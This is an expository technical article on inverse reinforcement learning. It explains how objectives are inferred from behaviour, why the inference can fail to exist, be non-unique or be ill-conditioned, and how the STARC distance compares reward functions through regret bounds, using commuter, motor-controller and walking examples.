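# Why a small change in behaviour can imply a very different objective

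## Inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes, and researchers assume that the agent tries, well or badly, to collect a large total. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but economists and control engineers had already studied closely related problems for decades.

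A commuter can reach the office in 20 minutes by a road through town or in 25 minutes by a road along the river, and she takes the river road every morning. We can infer her preferences from this only if we assume something about how she chooses. If she knows both travel times and picks whatever suits her best, then taking the river road must be worth at least five extra minutes to her. If she wrongly believes that the town road is closed, her choice is no evidence of whether she likes the river. And if, implausibly, she always picked the option she liked least, the same choice would show that she prefers the town road. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on route choice, makes the general point that we can infer payoffs from choices only relative to assumptions about how the world responds, which options were open, what the traveller knew, and what random influences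 were at work.

Every inference from behaviour to objective therefore rests on an assumed rule that turns objectives into behaviour. Researchers call this rule the behavioural model.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s* (the commuter is at the junction), takes an action *a* (she turns left), and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. A policy π fully describes the agent's behaviour by giving the probability π(a | s) that it takes action *a* in state *s*.

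Later rewards count for less. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for each step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1 today. The discounted total along one path is the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Both the world and the agent's choices may be random, so the same policy can produce different paths. A policy's expected return is the average of G over those paths, and it ranks all policies from worst to best.

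One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The value Q(s, a) of an action is the expected return from taking *a* now and acting as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here E is the average over the states *s′* that might come next, and *b* runs over the actions available there.

### Three behavioural models

Most algorithms in the field assume one of three behavioural models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

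Perfect optimality is the simplest, and it is the one that Ng and Russell used. The agent takes only actions of the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

When several actions tie for best, the model puts no constraint on how the agent divides its choices among them.

People make mistakes, and a second model allows for this. Under Boltzmann choice the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

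π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal. Every action has some positive probability, but worse mistakes are rarer.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into what the agent is after. The agent maximises the expected value of

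Σ γᵗ · ( Rₜ + α·H(π(· | sₜ)) )

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability (zero when the agent is certain to take one action, highest when all actions are equally likely), and α is the weight on it. The resulting policy again has an exponential form, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_α(s, a)/α), but with a "soft" value in place of Q:

Q_α(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γα · log Σ_b exp(Q_α(s′, b)/α) ]

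In a single isolated choice, maximum causal entropy is the same as Boltzmann choice with β = 1/α, but their predictions can differ over several steps. Suppose the town road leads to a junction with one way onward, the river road leads to a junction with two, and all three onward routes are equally good. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 splits her mornings evenly, because the best continuation is equally good either way. Under maximum causal entropy, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, she takes the river road about 65 per cent of the time, because the soft value is higher when there are two good continuations. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of limited rationality. For example, a traveller who may slip up will often prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route that depends on making every connection.

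The objective inferred from a record of behaviour depends on the assumed model of choice. Suppose a commuter has two roads to choose from and takes the river road on nine mornings out of ten. If she is perfectly optimal, she never takes an inferior road, so the two roads must be equally good. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the river road is better by log 9, or about 2.2 units of reward. With β = 0.1, it is better by about 22 units.

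### Running the model backwards

A behavioural model is a function *f* that maps a reward function R (the objective) to a policy π (the behaviour), so f(R) = π. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes this forward map. A programmer supplies the reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and the machine finds a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from π and looks for an R with f(R) = π. The set of all such reward functions is the feasible set.

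For the noisy models the backward calculation has two stages. Ratios of choice probabilities give differences in value:

Q_α(s, a) − Q_α(s, b) = α · log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) )

The next step is to solve the equation that defines Q_α for the rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of 40 numbers, but a policy has only 30 free ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even an observer who knew exactly what the discount rate was and how the environment worked would be ten numbers short, one for each state.

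Several fields have separately arrived at the problem of inferring an objective from behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) traces it to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, still the usual name in engineering. Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer tastes from choices. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences has mostly dealt with one-step decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions.

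Economists model sequences of choices with dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust developed in the 1980s. It attributes noise to factors hidden from the observer. The agent always picks the best option, but each option carries a bonus or penalty that changes from day to day and that only the agent can see, such as the commuter's mood or a parcel to drop off. If these shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the observer sees exponential choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and maximum causal entropy obey the same equations and produce the same policy when the shocks and the entropy weight are on matching scales, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. They still differ as explanations, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it unclear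 why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it varies continuously with the data. We can check all three in the commuter example.

Whether any reward function can explain the observed behaviour depends on the behavioural model. Under perfect optimality one always exists, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Under Boltzmann choice, no finite reward produces a driver who never takes the town road, because the model gives every road some probability. When a reward function does fit, it is almost never the only one. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy", described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and proposed choosing from that set a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply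 as possible from the alternatives.

When the inverse map from behaviour to objectives is not continuous, a small change in behaviour can imply a very different objective. This is a separate problem from having many solutions. Heat flow is the textbook comparison. Two metal bars that had quite different temperature patterns an hour ago may be nearly identical now, so a slight measurement error can lead to the wrong conclusion about their earlier temperatures. Similarly, very different objectives can produce nearly the same behaviour, and inferring the objective then magnifies small differences in behaviour. Sometimes the inverse is continuous but so steep that ordinary measurement error swamps the answer, and mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Measurement error is always present in practice, because observers estimate a policy from a limited number of choices. The reward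 enters the calculation only implicitly, through the equation linking present and future values, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the passage of errors from the estimated policy to the estimated reward as something that must be controlled.

### Changes of reward that alter no ranking

Some differences between reward functions don't affect the agent in a given environment. These differences are of three basic kinds, and any sensible measure of how far apart two objectives are has to ignore them.

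Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the commuter drives from home to a bridge and then to the office, with γ = 0.9. The bridge has a potential of 10, and every other location has a potential of zero.

- Under R₁ the two legs earn 0 and 10, and the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
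- Under R₂ they earn 9 and 0, and the return is 9 + 0 = 9.

Driving back and forth to collect the 9 repeatedly would gain her nothing, because the leg from the bridge to home now carries a penalty of 10, which is 9 after discounting. Along any path, the added terms cancel in this way, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved the converse result that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.

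Potential shaping also accounts for the ten missing numbers, since a potential has one number for each state. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward for each choice is the logarithm of its observed probability. With a noise scale of 1, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the behaviour is. It describes an agent for whom every future is worth exactly zero, so only the present step counts. The agent's real reward function may include many distant goals, yet it differs from this one only by shaping.

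Outcome redistribution changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average fixed. For example, a bus might arrive on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2.

- A passenger who gets 5 from punctuality and 0 from lateness expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 from taking the bus.
- A passenger who gets 0 from punctuality and 20 from lateness expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.

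Both will board the bus on the same occasions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced this class of changes, called S′-redistribution. The class also includes arbitrary changes to the reward for outcomes that never happen. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, no such changes are possible because there is nothing to redistribute.

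Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the town road is worth 1 and the river road 2, tripling them gives 3 and 6, and the river road is still better. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other.

Behaviour can carry more or less information than the ranking. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 takes the river road 73 per cent of the time when the values are 1 and 2, and 95 per cent of the time when they are 3 and 6. So if the amount of noise is known, behaviour reveals the scale of the reward, and Skalse and colleagues show that both noisy models determine the reward function up to shaping and redistribution alone. This requires knowing β, because tripling the rewards and dividing β by three leaves the behaviour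 unchanged. A perfectly optimal policy reveals less than the ranking, because it shows which actions are best but not how the others compare.

### Copying an agent and finding out what it wants

How much this matters depends on what the inferred objective will be used for. One use is imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The algorithm may never recover the expert's own reward, which is unknown, but the paper shows that the policy performs nearly as well as the expert by that reward, which is good enough for imitation.

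The Google Maps work is mostly imitation, and is a large-scale version of the commuter's problem. Barnes and colleagues inferred rewards for road segments from the trips of real drivers, on a network with about 200 million states. They then measured how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the one the driver took. For car journeys, the share of exact matches rose from about 43 per cent, with a hand-designed penalty system, to about 50 per cent. That is a large gain for a route planner, but it measures how well the rewards predict routes, and the paper acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same trips. The choice to learn rewards still matters a little for imitation. The team learned rewards rather than a policy partly because one set of road rewards works for every destination, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each.

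The other use is to find out what the agent wants, so the reward function is itself the result. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning this way to study animal behaviour. Economists estimate preferences because they hope to predict choices under conditions that haven't yet been observed. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of car taxes in Denmark. Danish taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world, and they have varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past data. The researchers therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

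Predictions like these depend on having the right objective, not just one that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust stress that reward functions that no observation could distinguish in the old environment can imply different behaviour in a new one. For example, if the bus company raises punctuality from 80 to 95 per cent, the value of the bus rises from 4 to 4.75 for the passenger who likes being on time, but falls from 4 to 1 for the one who likes being late. An analyst who wrongly concluded that passengers like being late would advise the company that better service drives customers away.

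## Three ways the inference fails

A problem is commonly called "ill-posed" when it fails any of Hadamard's three conditions (existence, uniqueness and continuity), but each condition can fail without the others. A controller with a single adjustable number is enough to show this.

### A controller with one gain

A motor holds a platform at a target height. The state x is the platform's distance from the target, and the action u is how far the motor moves it in one step:

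x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The motor follows the rule u = −kx. The number k, its gain, is the fraction of the error that it removes at each step. An observer assumes that this rule minimises the sum, over all future steps, of

q x² + r u²

where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort, and neither is negative. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so behaviour can reveal only the ratio q/r. Engineers call this kind of problem, with linear motion and a quadratic cost, a linear quadratic regulator.

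To find the ratio, write the lowest achievable total cost from state x as Px². The best action minimises r u² + P(x + u)², which is the effort now plus the cost of the error that remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives ru + P(x + u) = 0, so the gain is k = P/(r + P), and therefore P = rk/(1 − k). The total cost must also equal the cost of this step plus the total from the next state:

P = q + rk² + P(1 − k)²

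This simplifies to q = kP, and substituting for P gives

q/r = k² / (1 − k)

| Gain k | Error left after one step | q/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 49 per cent | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 per cent | 98 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 per cent | 998 |
| 1 | none | infinite (effort is free) |
| 1.01 | 1 per cent, on the far side | −102 |

### No cost fits

With a gain of 1.01, the motor overshoots slightly. No trade-off between error and effort can justify this, because a gain of 1 takes less effort and leaves no error. The formula gives a negative ratio, so one of the weights would have to be negative. A negative weight on error would reward the agent for leaving the platform off target forever. With a negative weight on effort, such as q = 102.01 and r = −1, a gain of 1.01 is the best way to bring the platform to its target. But the agent could reduce its total cost without limit by making the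 error grow twelvefold at every step instead.

A motor with a gain of 1.5 is not optimal under any cost of the assumed form, and neither is any motor with nearly the same gain. The inference fails here because no such cost exists, not because the answer is unstable or ambiguous.

Kálmán's 1964 paper on inverse optimal control was about this question. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, divide his problem into two parts: finding the conditions under which a given controller is optimal for some quadratic cost, and finding all the costs for which it is optimal. Kálmán worked in continuous time, where the answer for our motor is different. If the motor adjusts continuously, q/r = k², so every positive gain is optimal for some cost, including gains of 1 or more. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, a letter from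 1977, gives a criterion for controllers that act in steps through a single input, and discusses how the discrete and continuous cases differ.

With more than one state variable, even a controller that never overshoots may have no cost that explains it. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, give an example with two quantities that each halve at every step if left alone. The agent can affect only the first. The controller pushes the first quantity in proportion to the second and ignores the first quantity's value. The system settles down, but no standard quadratic cost explains the controller. An agent would have a reason to push the first quantity only if it cared about that quantity, and then it would also react to its value.

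An observer can also create the problem by measuring inaccurately. A motor with a true gain of 0.99 is optimal for some cost, but if the observer measures the gain as 1.01, the search for a cost will fail. Nguyen and Dao therefore minimise the mismatch, rather than require an exact fit, when they work from estimated gains. For controllers that aren't optimal for any cost, Li and colleagues similarly look for the cost whose optimal controller is closest.

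The other way out is to allow more kinds of cost. The cost

(u + 1.01x)²

is zero when u = −1.01x and positive otherwise, so it makes the overshooting motor optimal. Multiplied out, it contains a term in x times u, a cross term, which the original form did not allow. Nguyen and Dao prove that once cross terms are available, every controller that stabilises its system is optimal for some quadratic cost.

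The cost (u + 1.01x)² describes an agent whose only goal is the behaviour itself. A cost of this form can be written for any gain, so a successful fit is no evidence that the agent is pursuing anything. Predictions based on it will also be poor if the agent does have a goal. If the motor weakened so that the platform moved only half as far as the motor pushed, an agent with q/r = 98 would push almost twice as hard as before, at 1.92x instead of 0.99x. An agent with the cost (u + 1.01x)² would keep pushing at 1.01x and remove only about half of the error.

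Motors with gains of 0.99 and 1.01 behave almost the same, but the observer has to assume different kinds of objective to explain them. The first objective trades off error against effort, while the second rewards either effort itself or following a formula.

Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, list such costs among the trivial answers. If some expression g(x, u) is always zero along the possible trajectories, then g² is a candidate cost. To avoid trivial answers, they search only a small family of simple costs, chosen in advance, and fix the overall size of the cost so that it cannot be zero. A small family may contain no good cost. There is some sign of this when using their method, because the mismatch between the behaviour and the best available cost then stays high however much computation one uses to reduce it.

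### Many costs fit

Allowing cross terms also means that one controller has many costs. Write the cost as q x² + 2n x u + u², with the weight on effort fixed at 1. The calculation above now gives

q = (1 − n) · k² / (1 − k)

and a motor with a gain of 0.5 is optimal for each of these:

- 0.5x² + u²
- 0.375x² + 0.5xu + u²
- 0.25x² + xu + u², which is (u + 0.5x)²

It is also optimal for everything in between. Yet the inference is stable. If the gain rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the factor k²/(1 − k) rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the whole line of fitting costs shifts by a few per cent.

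Extra solutions can appear without cross terms too. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study agents that minimise their average cost per step over an unlimited time. They prove that recovering the cost is in general ill-posed, even for an observer who already knows the weight on effort, and they give the exact condition under which a second cost fits. One of their examples behaves like a cart. The agent's push changes the speed, and the speed changes the position:

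speed(t+1) = speed(t) + u(t)

position(t+1) = position(t) + speed(t)

The agent's cost is position² + u². For any small enough positive α, the following cost gives exactly the same controller:

position² + α(speed² + 2 · speed · position) + u²

Ignoring random disturbances, the added part equals α times the difference between the square of the next position and the square of the present position. This is potential shaping, so the differences cancel over a long run. The added part can look like an additional concern about speed because the cart's next position depends on its present speed and position, not on the present push.

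This is not a problem for an observer who only wants to predict how the cart will move. Zhang and Ringh construct an estimator whose gain converges to the true gain as data accumulate, although the cost function it estimates may not be the agent's.

A deadline can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the motor has a fixed number of moves, q/r is 0.5, and the final error carries the same weight as every other. Far from the deadline, the gain is 0.50. It falls to 0.49 with three moves left, 0.45 with two left, and 0.33 on the last move, because fewer later steps benefit from a smaller error. An agent that only wants to remove half of the error at each step, and does not otherwise care where the platform ends up, keeps its gain at 0.5 to the end. The observer now has several gains to compare instead of one. In the cart example, the added part of the cost function no longer cancels at the end, so it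 changes the last moves.

*Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents* (Zhang and Ringh, 2021) proves that the weights on the state are unique in this setting if the observer knows the weight on effort, the final state carries the same weights as earlier ones, the agent's actions can steer every state variable, and there are more time steps than state variables. The result holds even if the observer sees only snapshots of a crowd of identical agents, such as a school of fish, and cannot tell which one moved where. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the weight on effort as unknown too, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering it uniquely from the full course of the gain over time.

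### The cost moves too far

For the motor without a deadline or cross terms, every gain between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one ratio q/r, so a cost exists and is unique. How precisely an observer can infer that ratio depends on the gain. If the measurement error is at most 0.005, the inferred ratio lies between 0.49 and 0.52 for a gain of 0.5, but between 65 and 198 for a gain of 0.99. If the error can be as large as 0.01, the range for a gain of 0.99 has no upper limit.

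The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, the relative change in the answer divided by a small relative change in the data. For the motor it is (2 − k)/(1 − k), which equals 3 at a gain of 0.5, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999.

This is ill-conditioning, and better data help. If the observer of the 0.99 motor measures the gain ten times as precisely, the range shrinks to between 93 and 103. The observer can reach any accuracy they need by measuring precisely enough.

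At a true discontinuity, no amount of precision is enough. If the observer assumes a trade-off between error and effort whenever one fits, and otherwise assumes a cost of the form (u + kx)², then every positive gain has exactly one cost. But a gain of 1 gives the cost x², while a gain of 1.000001 gives (u + 1.000001x)². If the motor then weakens by half, the predicted push is 2x in the first case and about x in the second. The observer could avoid this jump by always choosing the closest trade-off, as Li and colleagues do, but would then have to treat every overshoot, however regular, as a mistake.

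How different the objectives look also depends on which ratio is reported. As the gain approaches 1, q/r goes to infinity, but r/q only falls from 0.010 at a gain of 0.99 to 0.001 at 0.999 and 0 at 1. On this second scale the three motors have almost the same objective, and in practice an agent that acted on the wrong ratio would do almost as well.

Zhang and Ringh show that a problem can have a unique solution and still be badly conditioned. They generated 500 random systems with a deadline, each with three state variables and one input, and gave their algorithm noise-free observations of 15 agents over 20 time steps. By their theorem, each problem had a single right answer. Even so, the recovered cost was sometimes far from the true one, although the gains were generally more accurate. The algorithm searches for the cost that minimises a function, and that function was nearly flat around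 the right answer.

Their explanation is that some of these systems are hard to control. An agent that can barely influence some feature of its surroundings will behave much the same whether or not it cares about that feature, so its behaviour gives little information about that part of its objective. Engineers use a controllability matrix to describe how well an input can steer a system, and the condition numbers of these matrices ranged from about 290 to 744,000.

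For comparison, Zhang and Ringh simulated points moving freely in a plane, a system with a condition number of 1, this time with noise. As the number of observed agents grew from 3 to nearly 50,000, the average error in the cost fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Noise was therefore a smaller obstacle than poor controllability, which caused trouble even with perfect observations.

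An observer can check for this in advance. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, consider agents with a deadline when the observer knows neither the cost nor how the system works. They define three numbers that an observer can estimate from the data:

- how varied the observed states are
- how much the gain changes over time, which is what allows the observer to separate the system's own motion from the effect of the agent's actions
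- how reliably a difference between two costs would show up in behaviour

Their bounds on the error grow rapidly as any of the three approaches zero. For our motor, the gain drops from 0.50 to 0.33 as the deadline approaches when q/r = 0.5, but only from 0.9900 to 0.9899 when q/r = 98.

In some settings, one can also prove that no jump occurs. Nakano (2021), in *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, studies agents in randomly disturbed systems and assumes that the observer knows the whole cost except one number, the penalty θ on squared effort. Even this number may be impossible to recover. In one example, the agent wants the final state to be small, but any effort makes the state grow, so the agent does nothing, whatever θ is.

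Nakano proves that θ is unique if the system and the costs are smooth enough and if, at some moment, there is a positive probability that the agent's action is neither zero nor at the limit of its range. At such a moment the agent could have done slightly more or slightly less, and the balance it strikes between the two determines θ. Under somewhat stronger conditions the inference is also continuous, so if a sequence of controllers converges to a given one, their penalties converge to its penalty. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not rule out severe ill-conditioning.

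### Recovering the costs of walking

Researchers who study movement want to know what people minimise when they walk, perhaps energy, strain on the joints or the risk of falling. Nobody knows the true objective, so researchers cannot check an inferred one against it. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the inference on a simulated walker whose objective they had chosen.

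The walker moves in two dimensions and has a torso, two thighs and two lower legs. Its cost is a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque, and how abruptly the torques change. The team computed the best gait for equal weights and for three other sets of weights, each penalising one of these terms more heavily. The algorithm received one step of each gait.

The method began by generating random variations on the observed step, adjusted to obey the laws of physics, and looked for weights under which the observed step scored better than all of them. It then computed the best step for those weights, added this to the list of alternatives, and repeated the process up to 25 times. It returned the weights, out of all those it had tried, whose best step most resembled the observed step. Under ideal conditions the average error in the weights was below 1 per cent.

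The team then introduced four imperfections, one at a time:

- random noise in the recorded motion, at 5 per cent of the size of each signal
- a model whose legs were 10 per cent too heavy
- a model that had to walk 10 per cent too fast
- three "distractor" costs that the walker did not really have, concerning the angle of the torso, the length of the step and the height of the swinging foot

Of these, noise distorted the weights least, and the estimate was still good, even though noise produced the largest mismatch between the reconstructed and recorded motion. A noisy recording generally breaks the laws of physics, so no objective can reproduce it exactly. Rebula and colleagues suggest that forcing the candidate steps to be physically possible smoothed the noise away.

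The distractor costs, by contrast, caused the largest errors in the weights, even though the reconstructed motion was about ten times as accurate as with any of the other imperfections. Most of the error in the weights arose in the case where the correct weights were equal. The algorithm came close to those weights during its search, but then settled on a mixture that gave substantial weight to distractors, because the resulting gait matched the observed one slightly better. A researcher who judged the result by how well it reproduced the walking would have had no reason to suspect that the weights were wrong.

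This test was easier than a study of real people would be, because the walker did minimise a cost and the three correct components were always among the candidates. Rebula and colleagues expect that human walking involves costs that nobody has thought to include. They also point out that an algorithm can misidentify a requirement as a preference. If a person lifts their feet high because the floor is uneven, but the model's floor is flat, the algorithm may infer a preference for lifting the feet. They propose fitting models with different sets of constraints to a range of experiments and checking whether the inferred weights stay the same.

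## When two behaviours or two objectives count as close

In the walking study, noise caused the largest error in the motion but the smallest in the weights. Whether a small change in behaviour implies a very different objective depends on how we measure differences between behaviours and between objectives. Changing either measure can make a stable inference look unstable, or the reverse.

### Distances between behaviours

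The most direct measure compares action probabilities, state by state:

‖π₁ − π₂‖ = √( Σ_s Σ_a (π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s))² )

The distance between two behaviours gives every state the same weight, whether the agent is there daily or once in ten years. Suppose two drivers take the same route to work and differ only at a junction they would reach if the bridge were closed, where one would turn left and the other right. The distance between their behaviours is √2, or about 1.41.

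This measure also does not capture how small differences add up over time. Suppose one driver stays on a motorway forever, while another leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns. Their policies are only 0.014 apart, but the second driver has a 63 per cent chance of leaving within 100 steps.

KL divergence compares the probabilities of whole paths, written ξ:

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σ_ξ P₁(ξ) · log( P₁(ξ) / P₂(ξ) )

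The KL divergence from π₁ to π₂ is the average strength of the evidence that a path produced by π₁ gives for π₁ over π₂. It ignores states that π₁ never visits, and it can be extremely sensitive to rare actions. For example, one commuter might never take the town road, while another takes it one morning in a thousand. The divergence for a single morning is 0.001 if π₁ is the first commuter, but infinite if π₁ is the second, because a single trip through town rules out the first. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies. It also ignores consequences, so a wrong turn that adds a minute counts as much as an equally likely one that adds an hour.

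The remaining measure compares how often each policy makes each step, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a, s′) = Σ_t γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at time t, takes a, and arrives in s′)

With γ = 0.99, the driver who never leaves the motorway spends 100 discounted steps on it and the other driver about 50, so this measure does reflect the difference. It doesn't cover what an agent would do in places its policy never takes it, so the two drivers who disagree about the junction beyond the closed bridge are at distance zero. It also gives little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps has about 0.5 per cent of the total weight.

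A policy's expected return J(π) is the sum, over all possible steps, of how often the policy visits each step times that step's reward. Two policies with nearly the same visit frequencies therefore have nearly the same expected return under any given reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, mention all three measures and hold that the plain difference in action probabilities captures what matters. This is mostly right for deciding whether an inference jumps. In a finite environment with discounting, policies whose action probabilities converge also converge in their visits, so an inference that jumps when measured by action probabilities also jumps when measured by visits. The choice of measure matters much more for deciding how steep an inference is, as the motorway example shows.

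### Why plain distance misleads for objectives

It is harder to find a good measure of the distance between objectives. Suppose a commuter's reward function R gives 1 for the town road and 2 for the river road. The plain distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values.

- R and 100R are 221 apart, yet they agree about every choice.
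- 0.01R and −0.01R are 0.04 apart, yet they disagree about every choice.

Shaping causes the same problem as rescaling, because adding a large potential can move a reward function arbitrarily far without changing how it ranks any two policies. Skalse and Abate criticise an earlier study of misspecification by Hong and colleagues for measuring plain distance between reward functions. In their own earlier work, Skalse and Abate avoided this problem by checking only whether two reward functions were equivalent, but that check cannot distinguish a small error from a large one.

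### The STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", proposes a family of distances that ignore exactly the changes that leave the ranking of policies the same. The version Skalse and Abate use has three steps.

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** Among all the reward functions that differ from R only in these two ways, take the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares. There is always exactly one. Call it c(R).
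2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is. Call the result s(R).
3. **Measure.** Take half the plain distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The first step removes the difference between the two bus passengers, who both expect a reward of 4. Leaving shaping aside, it replaces each passenger's rewards with the smallest pair that has that average, which is 4.71 for punctuality and 1.18 for lateness.

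Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between the town road, the river road and the train, and nothing else changes. With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so the first step subtracts their average. If her rewards are (0, 1, 2) in that order, the first step gives (−1, 0, 1) and the second gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The table compares her with five other commuters.

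| Rewards for town, river, train | After steps 1 and 2 | Distance from (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 30, 50) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.5 |
| (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| (3, 0, 3) | (0.41, −0.82, 0.41) | 0.71 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that two objectives rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. The distance is 0.5 when one agent has preferences and the other is indifferent between all policies, like the commuter with (5, 5, 5). Two agents that both have preferences can also be 0.5 apart, as with (0, 2, 1). Objectives are at right angles when their standardised rewards have zero correlation. Skalse and Abate give the distance between such objectives as about 0.5, but their formula gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, as for the commuter with (3, 0, 3).

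### Why the distance tracks regret

Because expected return is a sum of visits times rewards, the first two steps can be described geometrically. The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a many-sided solid. A reward function gives a direction in the same space and ranks policies by how far they lie in that direction. The first step removes the parts of a reward function that point in directions in which no two policies differ. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on *s*, *a* and *s′* has 400 numbers, but only 30 dimensions are left after this step, as many as there are free numbers in a policy. The second step leaves only the direction. The wider the angle between the directions of two objectives, the more a change of policy can lower the return under one while raising it under the other.

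Skalse and colleagues turn this into two theorems about regret. Suppose R₁ is the true objective and R₂ the inferred one, and that R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Somebody who trusted R₂ would then have no objection to a switch from π₁ to π₂. The first theorem limits how much such a switch can lose by the true objective:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the range between the best and worst possible returns, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the objectives or policies. By the second theorem, for any two objectives, some switch of this kind loses at least L times the same range times the distance, where L is another positive constant. So a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

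Suppose the commuter's true rewards are 0 for the town road, 1 for the river road and 2 for the train, a range of 2 per morning. An observer infers rewards of 0, 2 and 1, at a distance of 0.5 from the true objective. An assistant that chose the best route by the inferred objective would send her along the river road instead of the train, which loses 1, or 50 per cent of the range. The worst switch that is no loss under the inferred objective is from the train to a coin toss between the two roads. The coin toss is worth 1 on average under the inferred objective, the same as the train, but her true reward falls from 2 to an average of 0.5, a loss of 75 per cent of the range.

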